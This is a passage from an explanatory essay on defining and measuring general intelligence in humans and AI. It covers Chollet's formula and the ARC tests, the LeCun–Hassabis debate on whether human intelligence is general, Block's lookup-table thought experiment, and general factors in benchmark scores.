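The ranking of learners under Chollet's formula can also change with the threshold. Suppose one learner reaches 60% accuracy after 10 examples and 90% after 1,000, while another needs 50 examples for 60% and 200 for 90%. If all the examples are equally informative, the first is more efficient at the lower threshold and the second at the higher one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning, but Chollet's formula doesn't, because it adds up information until the system reaches the threshold.

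The measured difficulty of a task also depends on the choice of reference machine. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024) considers a task whose difficulty is 1/100, the ratio of 1 bit to 100 bits. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, the difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. In one such language, every program begins with the same million wasted bits.

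If S is 1,000 bits long in the original language, the slow learner scores more than ten times as much as the hard-coded system. In the padded language it scores only about 6% more, and it would score less if its experience were 0.9 instead of 0.8. Padding adds a million bits to the numerator of G, but the extra bits cancel in priors and experience because these depend on differences between complexities. An obvious reply, which Gurevich accepts in principle, is to fix one language with as little built-in information as possible.

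### Is pretraining a prior or experience?

The formulas also need a starting point, I₀. Large language models first go through *pretraining*, a long stage in which they learn from an enormous collection of text. What a model learns from that text counts as a prior if the starting point is the pretrained model when it is first given the task, but as experience if the starting point is the untrained network.

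The score depends on whether pretraining counts as a prior or as experience. Suppose the untrained network contains 0.1 of a solution, pretraining supplies another 0.6, and a few examples of the task supply the last 0.1 the network needs. The denominator is 0.8 if pretraining is a prior. It may be much larger if pretraining is experience, because information that the network was slow to absorb counts each time it appears. If the 0.6 had to appear five times, the denominator would be 3.2. The difficulty can change as well, since it depends on both the initial system and the curriculum.

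It is also debatable whether pretraining should lower a model's score at all. Chollet divides human priors into reflexes, knowledge about the world, and *meta-learning priors*, which are assumptions about how to learn, for example that causes and effects are continuous in space and time. He wants to control only for knowledge, because he regards how people learn as part of intelligence itself. The formula for P partly does this, since a general method of learning contains little information about any one solution. But a pretrained model may have acquired both knowledge and better ways of learning, and Chollet admits that the line between them is subjective, because knowledge makes learning easier.

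Chollet argued about this in 2024 with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel claimed that pretraining makes models better at learning new tasks. His example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after being given a dictionary and a grammar book, though the language was not in its training data. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template among those it had memorised. He said that if Patel were right, language models would do well at the simple but unfamiliar puzzles in ARC, a test Chollet had designed.

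Language models did badly at those puzzles then, but models that reason at length before answering have since done well. This supports Patel only if the models hadn't practised on similar puzzles, because Chollet had said beforehand that success after training on millions of them would still be memorisation. Chollet also told Patel that bigger models learn from fewer examples because they have "more reusable building blocks". These building blocks are knowledge, but they also improve learning, so it is hard to say which side of Chollet's distinction they fall on.

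### The human frame of reference

Chollet's practical solution is to compare only systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks to the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience on average. For a comparison with humans, he wants machines to start with what humans know at birth, and he takes his list of this knowledge from *Core Knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology.

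According to this theory, humans are born with four sets of assumptions. They expect objects to hold together, to go on existing and to affect one another only by contact. They expect some objects to be agents that pursue goals efficiently. They can compare, add and subtract small numbers. They have a basic grasp of distance, direction and whether one thing is inside or outside another. Chollet thinks the list must be short and largely shared with other primates, because assumptions can evolve into our genes only if they stay true of the environment for a very long time. Some psychologists add a fifth set, about social partners.

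The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puts these recommendations into practice. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words, arrows or other symbols that people have to learn.

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, found gaps in these controls. Several puzzles need the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which aren't on Chollet's list. The list includes addition, which can be used to derive multiplication and eventually prime numbers, but doesn't specify how far a puzzle may build on it. ARC also limits the examples in each puzzle but not earlier training, and some entrants in a 2024 competition trained their systems on large numbers of artificial puzzles. *Definitional alignment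 before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. These are faults in the test, and the definition could be applied much more widely.

Chollet prefers human tasks because he thinks every measure of intelligence needs a scope, and tasks relevant to humans are the only scope researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place all agents on one absolute scale. He thinks that human abilities cover only a small part of all conceivable tasks, and that universal intelligence is the wrong goal for AI. Machines could still surpass humans by learning more efficiently within the human scope or by having a broader one.

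Pfister and Jud reply that a tester can set any goal in any world as long as success is measurable. They define an agent as more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. They propose to test each system once in each of ten unfamiliar worlds. In one, the system might control a robot that builds housing on a simulated Mars, and in another it might make a chemical element on a gas planet with four spatial dimensions. They worry that a human frame of reference would build human assumptions into machines. Core Knowledge could then hold a system back where those assumptions fail, just as classical physics would in the quantum world.

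Their proposal shows that the scope needn't be human, but somebody still has to choose it. They concede that their worlds would have to run on existing computers and would reflect the limits of human imagination. They also don't say how to weigh diversity against efficiency, whereas Chollet at least gives a formula.

### Does the measure punish knowledge?

A system that contains the solution from the start has a generalisation difficulty of zero, so it scores zero on that task. By contrast, *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) counts a language model that reliably solves a certain kind of problem as intelligent in that domain, even if its parameters are frozen and all randomness is removed so that it can no longer learn. The paper treats learning efficiency as a separate dimension.

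The measure can give odd results for people too. If measurement starts when a chess grandmaster sits down at the board, the grandmaster scores close to zero at chess, and a beginner who learns the game in a month scores far higher. Chollet avoids this by measuring from birth. For machines, he recommends tests on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

Such tasks become harder to find as training gets broader. Patel asked why it should matter whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks if its training covers everything people do. Chollet answered that no training can cover everything, because the world keeps changing, and that if it didn't, we would have evolved fixed behaviour instead of intelligence. They disagree partly about how different future tasks will be from today's. A frozen model may be enough for an employer whose work never changes, but its present skill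 is weak evidence of how it would cope if the work did change.

### Can something be general within a limited scope?

Chollet writes that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues reject his definition because they consider this a contradiction in terms. They argue that the wording matters because it names the goal of a whole field, and that the belief that humans are general has led people to aim for machines that merely imitate humans.

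People often use "general" for something broad but limited. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness but provides only medical care. Chollet's formula would stay the same if he called the result "broad intelligence". Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge systems by how fast they learn important tasks, which also requires someone to decide which tasks are important.

The no-free-lunch theorems are a stronger objection to some of Chollet's later statements than to his 2019 definition. In a 2024 interview, he described general intelligence as the ability to approach any problem and master it quickly with very little data. If "any problem" means all possible problems, weighted equally, the theorems rule out such an ability. The 2019 definition avoids this difficulty by making its scope explicit.

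### From the formula to a test

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Gurevich points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of Kolmogorov complexity. He also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with his formulas, and concludes that they serve as inspiration rather than as a foundation. Chollet suggests using a computable approximation, which would be enough for many purposes, but different approximations could rank systems differently.

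Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who replied that Chollet has a model, but that it isn't clear which real phenomenon it captures. Researchers can answer a similar question about an IQ test by showing that its scores predict success at school or work. Chollet says that for a good test of machine intelligence, researchers should likewise establish how well its scores predict success at real-world tasks.

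Later versions of Chollet's definition are simpler. In the 2025 edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he defines intelligence as the ratio at which a system converts relevant information, innate or acquired, into an "operating area" of new situations it can handle. Difficulty is no longer a separate term in the formula. Instead, the tester fixes the information available to the system and chooses tasks that differ enough from it. Chollet also divides intelligence into two abilities, extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them in new situations. He now gives more weight to the amount of computation a system uses, which was an optional consideration in 2019. He writes that a chess player who has to enumerate every possible move is not very intelligent.

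The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the newest version of the test, measures efficiency only by counting actions. The test-taker explores small video games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs to finish each level compared with humans. Reasoning between actions doesn't affect the score, so a system that uses a huge amount of computation before every move can still do well, although it would rate lower by the textbook's standard. The list of assumed priors now includes gravity, momentum and bouncing, and no longer includes counting.

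The foundation also uses program length to check that its games are new. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined. For example, two games with 100-line solutions would fail the check if a program of 100 lines or fewer solved both. The check is a rough, computable analogue of generalisation difficulty, since both measure how much of one solution is still missing once another is available.

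In a more recent post, Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", so that beyond some point further improvement hardly matters. His 2019 formula has no such limit, because the ratio grows indefinitely as priors and experience shrink towards zero. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell accepts that there is a limit but argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that it depends on the kind of problem. A mind could be close to the best possible for problems that break into a few parts, but far from it for problems such as protein folding, in which thousands of parts interact. Towell takes Solomonoff induction as the theoretical optimum, but its forecasts depend on the choice of reference machine, so it doesn't set a limit independent of context either.

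## Is human intelligence general, or fitted to human circumstances?

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

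Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he called brains "extremely general". He said a system with the brain's kind of architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed to what people have done with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, such as inventing chess and building 747s.

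### Blind spots and definitions

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answered Hassabis in February 2026. They deny confusing the two terms, and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. In their view, people call humans general because an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly, and because humans can train for almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people first define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

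They add that a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. This is true of every finite system, because its memory is limited, and nearly all of these functions are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn. By this standard everything is specialised, so calling humans specialised does not distinguish them from Deep Blue.

The feeling that human intelligence is general is poor evidence that it is, because people can have gaps they don't notice. Nobody notices the eye's blind spot in daily life, for example, and Edme Mariotte had to find it by experiment in the seventeenth century. Experiments can also reveal gaps in human thinking.

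Goldfeder and colleagues also object to the usual definitions of artificial general intelligence. They require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They find it inconsistent to define general intelligence as matching a well-educated adult, because humans aren't general. They also say that nobody could assess whether systems "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's charter puts it, without an ever-growing set of benchmarks. Dropping the word "general" would largely answer the objection about consistency, but not the one about assessment.

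They propose a different goal, which they call *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They don't define "useful", and their goal is broader than several they reject. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns, because a checklist of skills would never end. They consider the goal feasible because the system needs only the ability to learn each task, but people who call humans general can likewise argue that humans need only that ability.

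### Short routes and long ones

We can look for specialisation by comparing two tasks that are similar in form but differ in how much they mattered to our ancestors. The *travelling salesperson problem* asks for the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics* gives 60 possible routes for six points and 20,160 for nine. For 60 points there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹, too many to check. An animal that visits several feeding sites saves energy by taking a short route, so natural selection may have favoured the ability to find one.

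In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) gave 28 people 28 travelling salesman problems, with feedback on the length of their routes. The participants' routes were close to the shortest possible. Acuña and Parada suggest that few problems of this kind are really hard, and that people's rules of thumb exploit the structure of a typical one.

Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, also asked people to find the longest route. They reasoned that if people find short routes using general spatial intelligence, they should be equally good at finding long ones. In two experiments, people were significantly better at finding short routes. Untrained adults reliably beat simple procedures at finding short routes through up to 60 points, but at finding long routes they did worse than the rule "always go to the farthest point you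 haven't visited".

For example, the shortest route through the corners of a 4 by 3 rectangle follows its four sides and has a length of 14. The longest uses both diagonals and the two long sides, for a length of 18, and the farthest-point rule finds it from any corner. Looking for a tidy outline can help a person find the shortest route, because that route never crosses itself on a flat map, but it doesn't help them find the longest.

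A computer with a table of distances can turn the problem of finding the longest route into that of finding the shortest by subtracting every distance from some large number. The route with the smallest total in the new table has the largest total in the old one, so a program that checks every route does equally well at both problems. Human skill seems to depend much more on how the points look. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, say that people rely mainly on perception, grouping the points into clusters and then refining a rough overall route into a detailed one.

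This is good evidence that people have an inductive bias suited to short routes. Chronicle and colleagues say their result is consistent with a specific, inborn ability, but it is also consistent with learning, since everyone has spent years taking short routes and almost nobody has practised taking long ones. The comparison is also weak evidence of what people could learn to do. Anyone can learn the farthest-point rule in a minute and then do as well as it does. People may therefore combine a specialised skill that works at a glance with a slower ability to follow rules, including rules that someone else discovered.

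### Four dimensions

People find their way around flat maps and solid objects easily, but nobody grows up in a world with four spatial dimensions. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews research on whether people can learn to cope with one.

In one experiment, five adults explored a four-dimensional maze on a screen, with colours from red to blue marking their position along the fourth direction. At the end of each maze they had to point back to the start. They practised at home for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. They improved quickly over about the first 20 laboratory trials and again after about 160, and they did better than two simulated navigators that used only three-dimensional reasoning.

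In another study, four adults judged distances and angles in four-dimensional shapes that appeared one slice at a time. They received no feedback, yet the true values accounted for 29% to 81% of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the condition. Three adults in a later study estimated the four-dimensional equivalent of volume, and their estimates also correlated with the true values. In the largest experiment, twelve people had up to three hours to explore a *hypercube*, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, and were then asked to navigate between checkpoints. Eight reached at least 70% of the checkpoints, three did poorly and one dropped out.

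Researchers dispute whether any of these people thought in four dimensions. For example, someone can get home through the maze by arithmetic, keeping a running total of their steps forward and back along each of the four directions and then reversing the totals. Distances are one-dimensional and angles two-dimensional even in a four-dimensional shape, and critics have argued that people can estimate the volume without picturing the whole shape.

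The objection matters for a theory of perception, but less for a measure of what people can do. Ogmen and colleagues describe people who wore glasses that turned the world upside down. With practice they could ride a bicycle through city streets, though the world generally still looked upside down to them. Similarly, a person who uses arithmetic to get through the maze has still solved it. These experiments suggest that the human limit to three dimensions is partly due to a lack of practice, and that some people can slowly get past it. The experiments are small and some participants failed, so they don't show that most people could manage the tasks.

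### Chess

LeCun's own example of a human weakness is chess. He says that we "suck" at it because we can't search through possible moves quickly enough or remember enough of them. Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the best human player ever, reached a peak rating of 2882. The strongest programs have ratings of around 3,600 on separate lists for computers. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, the rating formula would give Carlsen an expected score of

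1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016,

or fewer than two points in a hundred games. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

This shows that the human ceiling in chess is low, but a low ceiling in one task is little evidence of how general human intelligence is. On Hernández-Orallo's definition, a system that is equally mediocre at everything is perfectly general. Showing that humans are specialised requires evidence that they are unusually bad at chess compared with other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore also appeal to *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard for computers, while chess turned out to be much easier for them. They explain the pattern by evolution, which made us good at what our survival required. The paradox is better evidence than Carlsen's rating because it covers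 strengths and weaknesses across tasks, though it still compares humans with only one kind of machine.

Chess also shows why speed of learning is hard to use as a measure. AlphaZero, a program from Hassabis's company, learned to play far better than any human within hours, but it played 44 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero learns in less time, but humans need fewer games to reach a high standard. Goldfeder and colleagues want learning to be fast "under realistic resource constraints", but which learner counts as faster depends on whether time or games are scarce.

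### Aircraft and the Moon

Natural selection could not have favoured skill at flying aircraft or working on the Moon, because none of our ancestors did either. Yet twelve people worked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and some of them drove a rover there. People also developed quantum mechanics, which had no bearing on survival in the Stone Age. Hassabis draws the opposite conclusion to LeCun from the example of chess. Carlsen may not play perfectly, but Hassabis finds it remarkable that brains like ours can play so well and that people invented the game at all.

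These achievements are strong evidence against the idea that people can do only what helped their ancestors to survive. Goldfeder and colleagues make the weaker claim that humans adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. How much this claim rules out depends on how one describes those tasks. A 747 is far outside the range if the evolved task was chipping a hand axe, but it is inside the range, along with almost everything else humans have built, if the task was making tools with other people.

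Engineers also change unfamiliar tasks until people can do them. A cockpit turns flying into moving levers and reading dials at a speed that suits human reactions, and a spacesuit surrounds the wearer with air. Someone who emphasises specialisation can say that the astronauts coped only with a version of the Moon's surface adapted to them. But people designed those adaptations, and designing a spacesuit is at least as far from ancestral life as wearing one.

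Both sides choose their examples after seeing the results. A list of human achievements leaves out everything people have failed at or never thought of trying, while the examples on LeCun's side, such as finding longest routes and playing chess against computers, are there because people do badly at them. Neither list is a fair sample from a task distribution specified in advance, so neither can show what fraction of tasks humans could learn.

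### Running a computation and learning it

Hassabis's theoretical argument is based on the *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal computers, and Hassabis says that brains and large AI models are approximately machines of this kind.

A person with enough paper and patience is close to a universal computer, one that can run any program. Alan Turing based his theoretical machine on a clerk who calculates with a pencil, and anyone who can follow simple instructions exactly can carry out any program by hand. Without the paper, the comparison is much weaker, because few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately universal.

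Universality is also not enough for general intelligence, because even a very simple machine can have it. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin described a universal machine with four internal states, six symbols and only 22 rules. It can run any program that a brain or a supercomputer can, but it learns nothing unless someone puts a learning program on its tape.

Being able to run a program is also different from being able to find it. Suppose a lock opens for one combination of 60 binary digits. Checking a combination is trivial, but a learner that tries one per second, and is told only whether the lock opened, will need about 18 billion years on average to find the right one. "Enough time and data" can therefore mean one sentence, if somebody reveals the combination, or a search longer than the age of the universe.

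Neural networks show the same gap in practice. Ogmen and colleagues note that even a three-layer network is a *universal approximator*: it can represent practically any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes. Such networks long had limited practical success because data and computing power were scarce. Ogmen and colleagues attribute later successes partly to more of both, and partly to built-in assumptions, such as that an object is the same wherever it appears in an image. These assumptions helped with images by making the networks less universal.

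Hassabis's claim is too strong if read literally, even for a brain with unlimited time and data. If the brain works by computation, Putnam's argument applies to it too, so there are computable sequences it could never learn to predict. The claim can still be true if the data may include the program itself, as when a teacher explains long division. People learn a great deal this way, but somebody had to discover the method before anyone could teach it.

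### What one person could do alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that most of what makes humans so capable is, like the paper and the teacher, outside the learner's head. In his view, our species spread across the world because people copy one another and improve what they copy, so useful knowledge accumulates over generations. No individual could work it all out in a lifetime, and people often follow good practices without knowing why they work.

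Henrich supports this with stories of explorers who were stranded where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha made food from nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless it is prepared in a particular way. Burke and Wills ate it without taking all the necessary steps, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Wills had scientific training, but he needed to learn a procedure that others had developed over a very long time.

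If Henrich is right, the 747 is evidence of what a large population with writing, schools and factories can do, but poor evidence about any single brain, since nobody could build one alone. One human's intelligence might then be much narrower than humanity's, just as one worker in an aircraft factory can do far less than the whole factory.

But individual humans can absorb more of a culture than other animals can. A baby born to Yandruwandha parents in 1861 and brought up in Melbourne would have learned English and arithmetic, and a baby from Melbourne brought up by the Yandruwandha would have learned to prepare nardoo. Human newborns are therefore broad learners, even though the skills come from other people. Henrich also cites an experiment in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from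 demonstrations. That suggests the human advantage begins with a bias towards learning from others. The bias is narrow in one sense, but it lets people learn almost anything that someone else can show or explain.

### Is the context part of what is intelligent?

Barack and Jaegle go further than Henrich and treat the context as part of the intelligent system. They define intelligence as a *disposition* to perform tasks, so an intelligent system would perform them in the right conditions, just as a fragile glass would break if struck. They then ask which system has this disposition.

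Their model is a circuit made from a battery, a wire and a socket. If someone screws in a bulb, it lights. None of the six smaller combinations, three single parts and three pairs, can light a bulb. The disposition to light a bulb therefore belongs to the whole circuit.

A disposition can exist without showing itself, so Barack and Jaegle need a way to tell a blocked disposition from an absent one. Suppose a second wire short-circuits the battery whenever someone screws in a bulb. Philosophers call something that interferes in this way a *fink*. The original circuit is still disposed to light the bulb, but the fink prevents it from doing so. Barack and Jaegle argue that nothing can be its own fink, because a system that always stops itself from responding has no disposition to respond. If the battery fails to light a bulb when nothing is interfering, the battery alone has no disposition to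 light one.

They apply this test to people. A man lost in the woods without his phone can't get back to his car, even though nothing is interfering with him. So either he has no disposition to navigate, or that disposition belongs to a larger system that includes his phone. They think every agent considered alone fails the test in the same way, because an agent's success always depends on something around it.

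Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is bound to a context, because changing the context can remove the ability. They also conclude that it is particular to tasks, because different tasks involve different contexts, and that it is incommensurable, meaning that agents in different contexts cannot be compared on a common scale.

The test depends on what counts as part of the system and what counts as the trigger. Barack and Jaegle treat the bulb as part of the trigger, and they say that a glass is fragile even though it can't break until something strikes it. One could treat the notebook and the streets as part of the trigger too. The man with the notebook would reach the museum if he were in Manhattan and had his directions with him, but someone who can't read would not. That is a difference between the two people, even though both need the notebook to succeed.

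Barack and Jaegle's third conclusion is also in tension with their answer to another objection. The objection is that if every change of context creates a new possessor of intelligence, the man with his notebook in the morning can't be compared with the same man in the evening. They answer that some features of a context can vary without making it a different context, just as x can vary in the line y = mx + b while m and b stay fixed, but they don't say which features. They also accept that a man with a notebook is more intelligent than the same man without one, if we measure success by how often he arrives. But if a measure of success lets us compare one man in two contexts, it should also let us compare two agents in the same series of contexts.

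### Keeping an ability when the context changes

The best reply to the claim that intelligence is incommensurable is that, although all agents depend on their contexts, some keep their abilities through many more changes than others do. A human chess player and a chess program both need a board, but if someone changes one rule, the human can hear the new rule and carry on, while the program may fail.

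Suppose we test a person and a specialised machine in 100 contexts. The person succeeds in 60 and the machine in three, two of which the person also manages. So the person does better in 58 contexts and the machine in one. If the other 99 contexts count equally, the machine scores higher overall only if the one context where it does better carries more than about 37% of the total weight. The comparison still depends on how we weight the contexts, but only very unusual weights would reverse it.

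The tests must also be fair to both. Barack and Jaegle point out that researchers long underestimated animals by testing them with cues and conditions very unlike those in their natural surroundings. An animal may fail such a test because of its design rather than a lack of ability. A fairer test would give each agent time to adapt and measure how long it took, which is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

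Barack and Jaegle's Stone Age toolmaker and button pusher of the year 3000 could take such a test by changing places. The toolmaker could probably learn to press the buttons within days, while the button pusher would need years to learn to make a good axe. Some of that difference arises because making axes is harder than pressing buttons, so the test would have to include many other tasks from both worlds before we could conclude much about the two men.

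## How does being general differ from appearing general?

Even a test with hundreds of varied tasks shows only how a system does on those tasks. The system might succeed because it has a method that works widely, or because somebody stored the right answers in it beforehand. Both explanations fit the scores, but they predict different results on tasks outside the test. The clearest examples of systems that appear general without being general are imaginary ones that only look up answers.

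### A machine that stores every conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), considered a definition based on this test, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He then described a machine that meets the definition.

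In Block's thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because words and time are limited. The programmers keep the conversations in which all of the second party's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After each further sentence from the judge, the machine picks a conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next sentence.

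Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour by looking up answers stored on tapes, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He accepts that Martians who think very differently from us could be intelligent, but he denies that looking up answers is enough. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

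One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. He roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that a counterexample to a definition of intelligence only has to be possible in principle. Another objection is that the machine can pass only tests up to a fixed length. Block answers that people have the same limitation, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

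The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This excludes the machine, because each extra sentence can multiply the size of its list by 10¹⁵. Block replies that Dennett thereby concedes his point, since the amended definition refers to what happens inside the system. He adds that it might exclude humans too, if our own methods avoid exponential growth only in conversations of ordinary length.

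*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is plausible if the behaviour includes what the machine would do after the stored conversations ran out. But a judge would see no evidence of this within the hour. The machine would even seem to learn. If the judge invented a card game, explained the rules and started to play, the machine would play properly, because the programmers had included that conversation.

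### The nearest stored case

Chollet's lookup table is closer to something people could build. It gives a new situation the response stored for the most similar old one. It generalises a little, because it can handle situations it has not stored. How far it generalises depends on its rule for measuring similarity, which adding data doesn't change.

Suppose such a table stores the squares of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. For any number between 0 and 1, it gives the square to within 0.01. With a million evenly spaced examples, the error in that range falls to about a millionth. But with either set of examples, the table returns 1 for the square of 10, because 1 is the nearest number stored.

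Chollet argued in 2019 that the neural networks of the time were much like this table. One of his examples, OpenAI Five, learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players, but within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. He allowed that later networks might generalise further, and experiments can test whether more varied training produces anything beyond a bigger table.

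### The cost of covering everything

A table can master a video game only if its examples cover the game's situations densely, and the number of situations grows very quickly with the number of features that describe them. With 100 features, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Storing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

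Even if the table answers from the nearest stored case, it can still need to be very large. Even if each stored case gave the right answer for every situation that differed from it in up to ten features, the table would need more than 6 × 10¹⁶ cases. For some tasks, using the nearest case doesn't help. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when an even number of features are present and "no" otherwise. Changing one feature always changes the answer, so a stored case that differs in just one feature gives the wrong answer. A program can solve the same task with a single bit of working memory, which it flips for each feature that is present.

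Any real system that succeeds across such a range must therefore *compress*, meaning that it uses something much shorter than a list of answers. This is a strong argument that a broadly successful system hasn't merely memorised everything, but it depends on how testers choose the situations. If they drew a thousand at random from the 2¹⁰⁰, a table with a quadrillion entries would have less than a one in a trillion chance of containing even one of them. But everyday situations are not equally common. If a million of them made up 99% of what a system encountered, a table covering only those million would score 99%.

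Compression also doesn't show that a system has a single general method, because a thousand separate rules, each for a different kind of situation, take up far less room than a full list. Block imagines a smaller version of his machine that combines a few stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for keywords, so a sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program was about 200 lines long, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

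Compression also doesn't show that a system can learn. The program that flips a bit handles 10³⁰ situations but will never do anything else.

### Test scores that rise and fall together

If success at many tasks depends on one ability, systems that do well on one task should tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people's scores on mental tests. He attributed it to *g*, a general intelligence that every test draws on to some extent. Researchers often measure the pattern by its *first principal component*, the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation among test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores.

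Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. In his model, the mind contains many independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, that each person's strength in one has no connection with their strength in another, and that all the elements vary equally from person to person. A score is the sum of a person's strengths in the 500 elements that the test uses. Any two tests will have about 250 elements in common, so their correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. More generally, if there are N elements and each test uses a fraction p of them, the correlation is

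p²N / pN = p.

If ten tests each use half the elements, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55% of the variation. That is within the usual range for human tests, although nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence.

People's g scores on different sets of tests also correlate closely, at above 0.95 in the results Krakauer cites. Thomson's model gives much the same result without a single underlying capacity. If two separate sets each contained 20 of his tests, the total scores would correlate at about 0.95, because each total would draw on nearly all the elements. The correlations alone therefore establish a statistical pattern, but not a single capacity that causes it. Krakauer calls the pattern *psychometric* g and the capacity *psychological* g.

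Chollet compares g with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to be good at swimming and sit-ups, so a set of athletic tests would have a general factor. That factor would not measure how well a human body copes with conditions on Venus. Likewise, intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do, so even a real general ability behind the scores might cover only a small part of all possible tasks.

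### General factors in AI benchmarks

Researchers have found strong general factors in the scores of language models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single general factor and some smaller links between benchmarks with related content. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for those in the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension accounts for most of the differences in scores on 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

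Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but only 77% after he removed the general improvement over time. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. He interprets this as growing specialisation, but the two groups contained only eight and four models, respectively.

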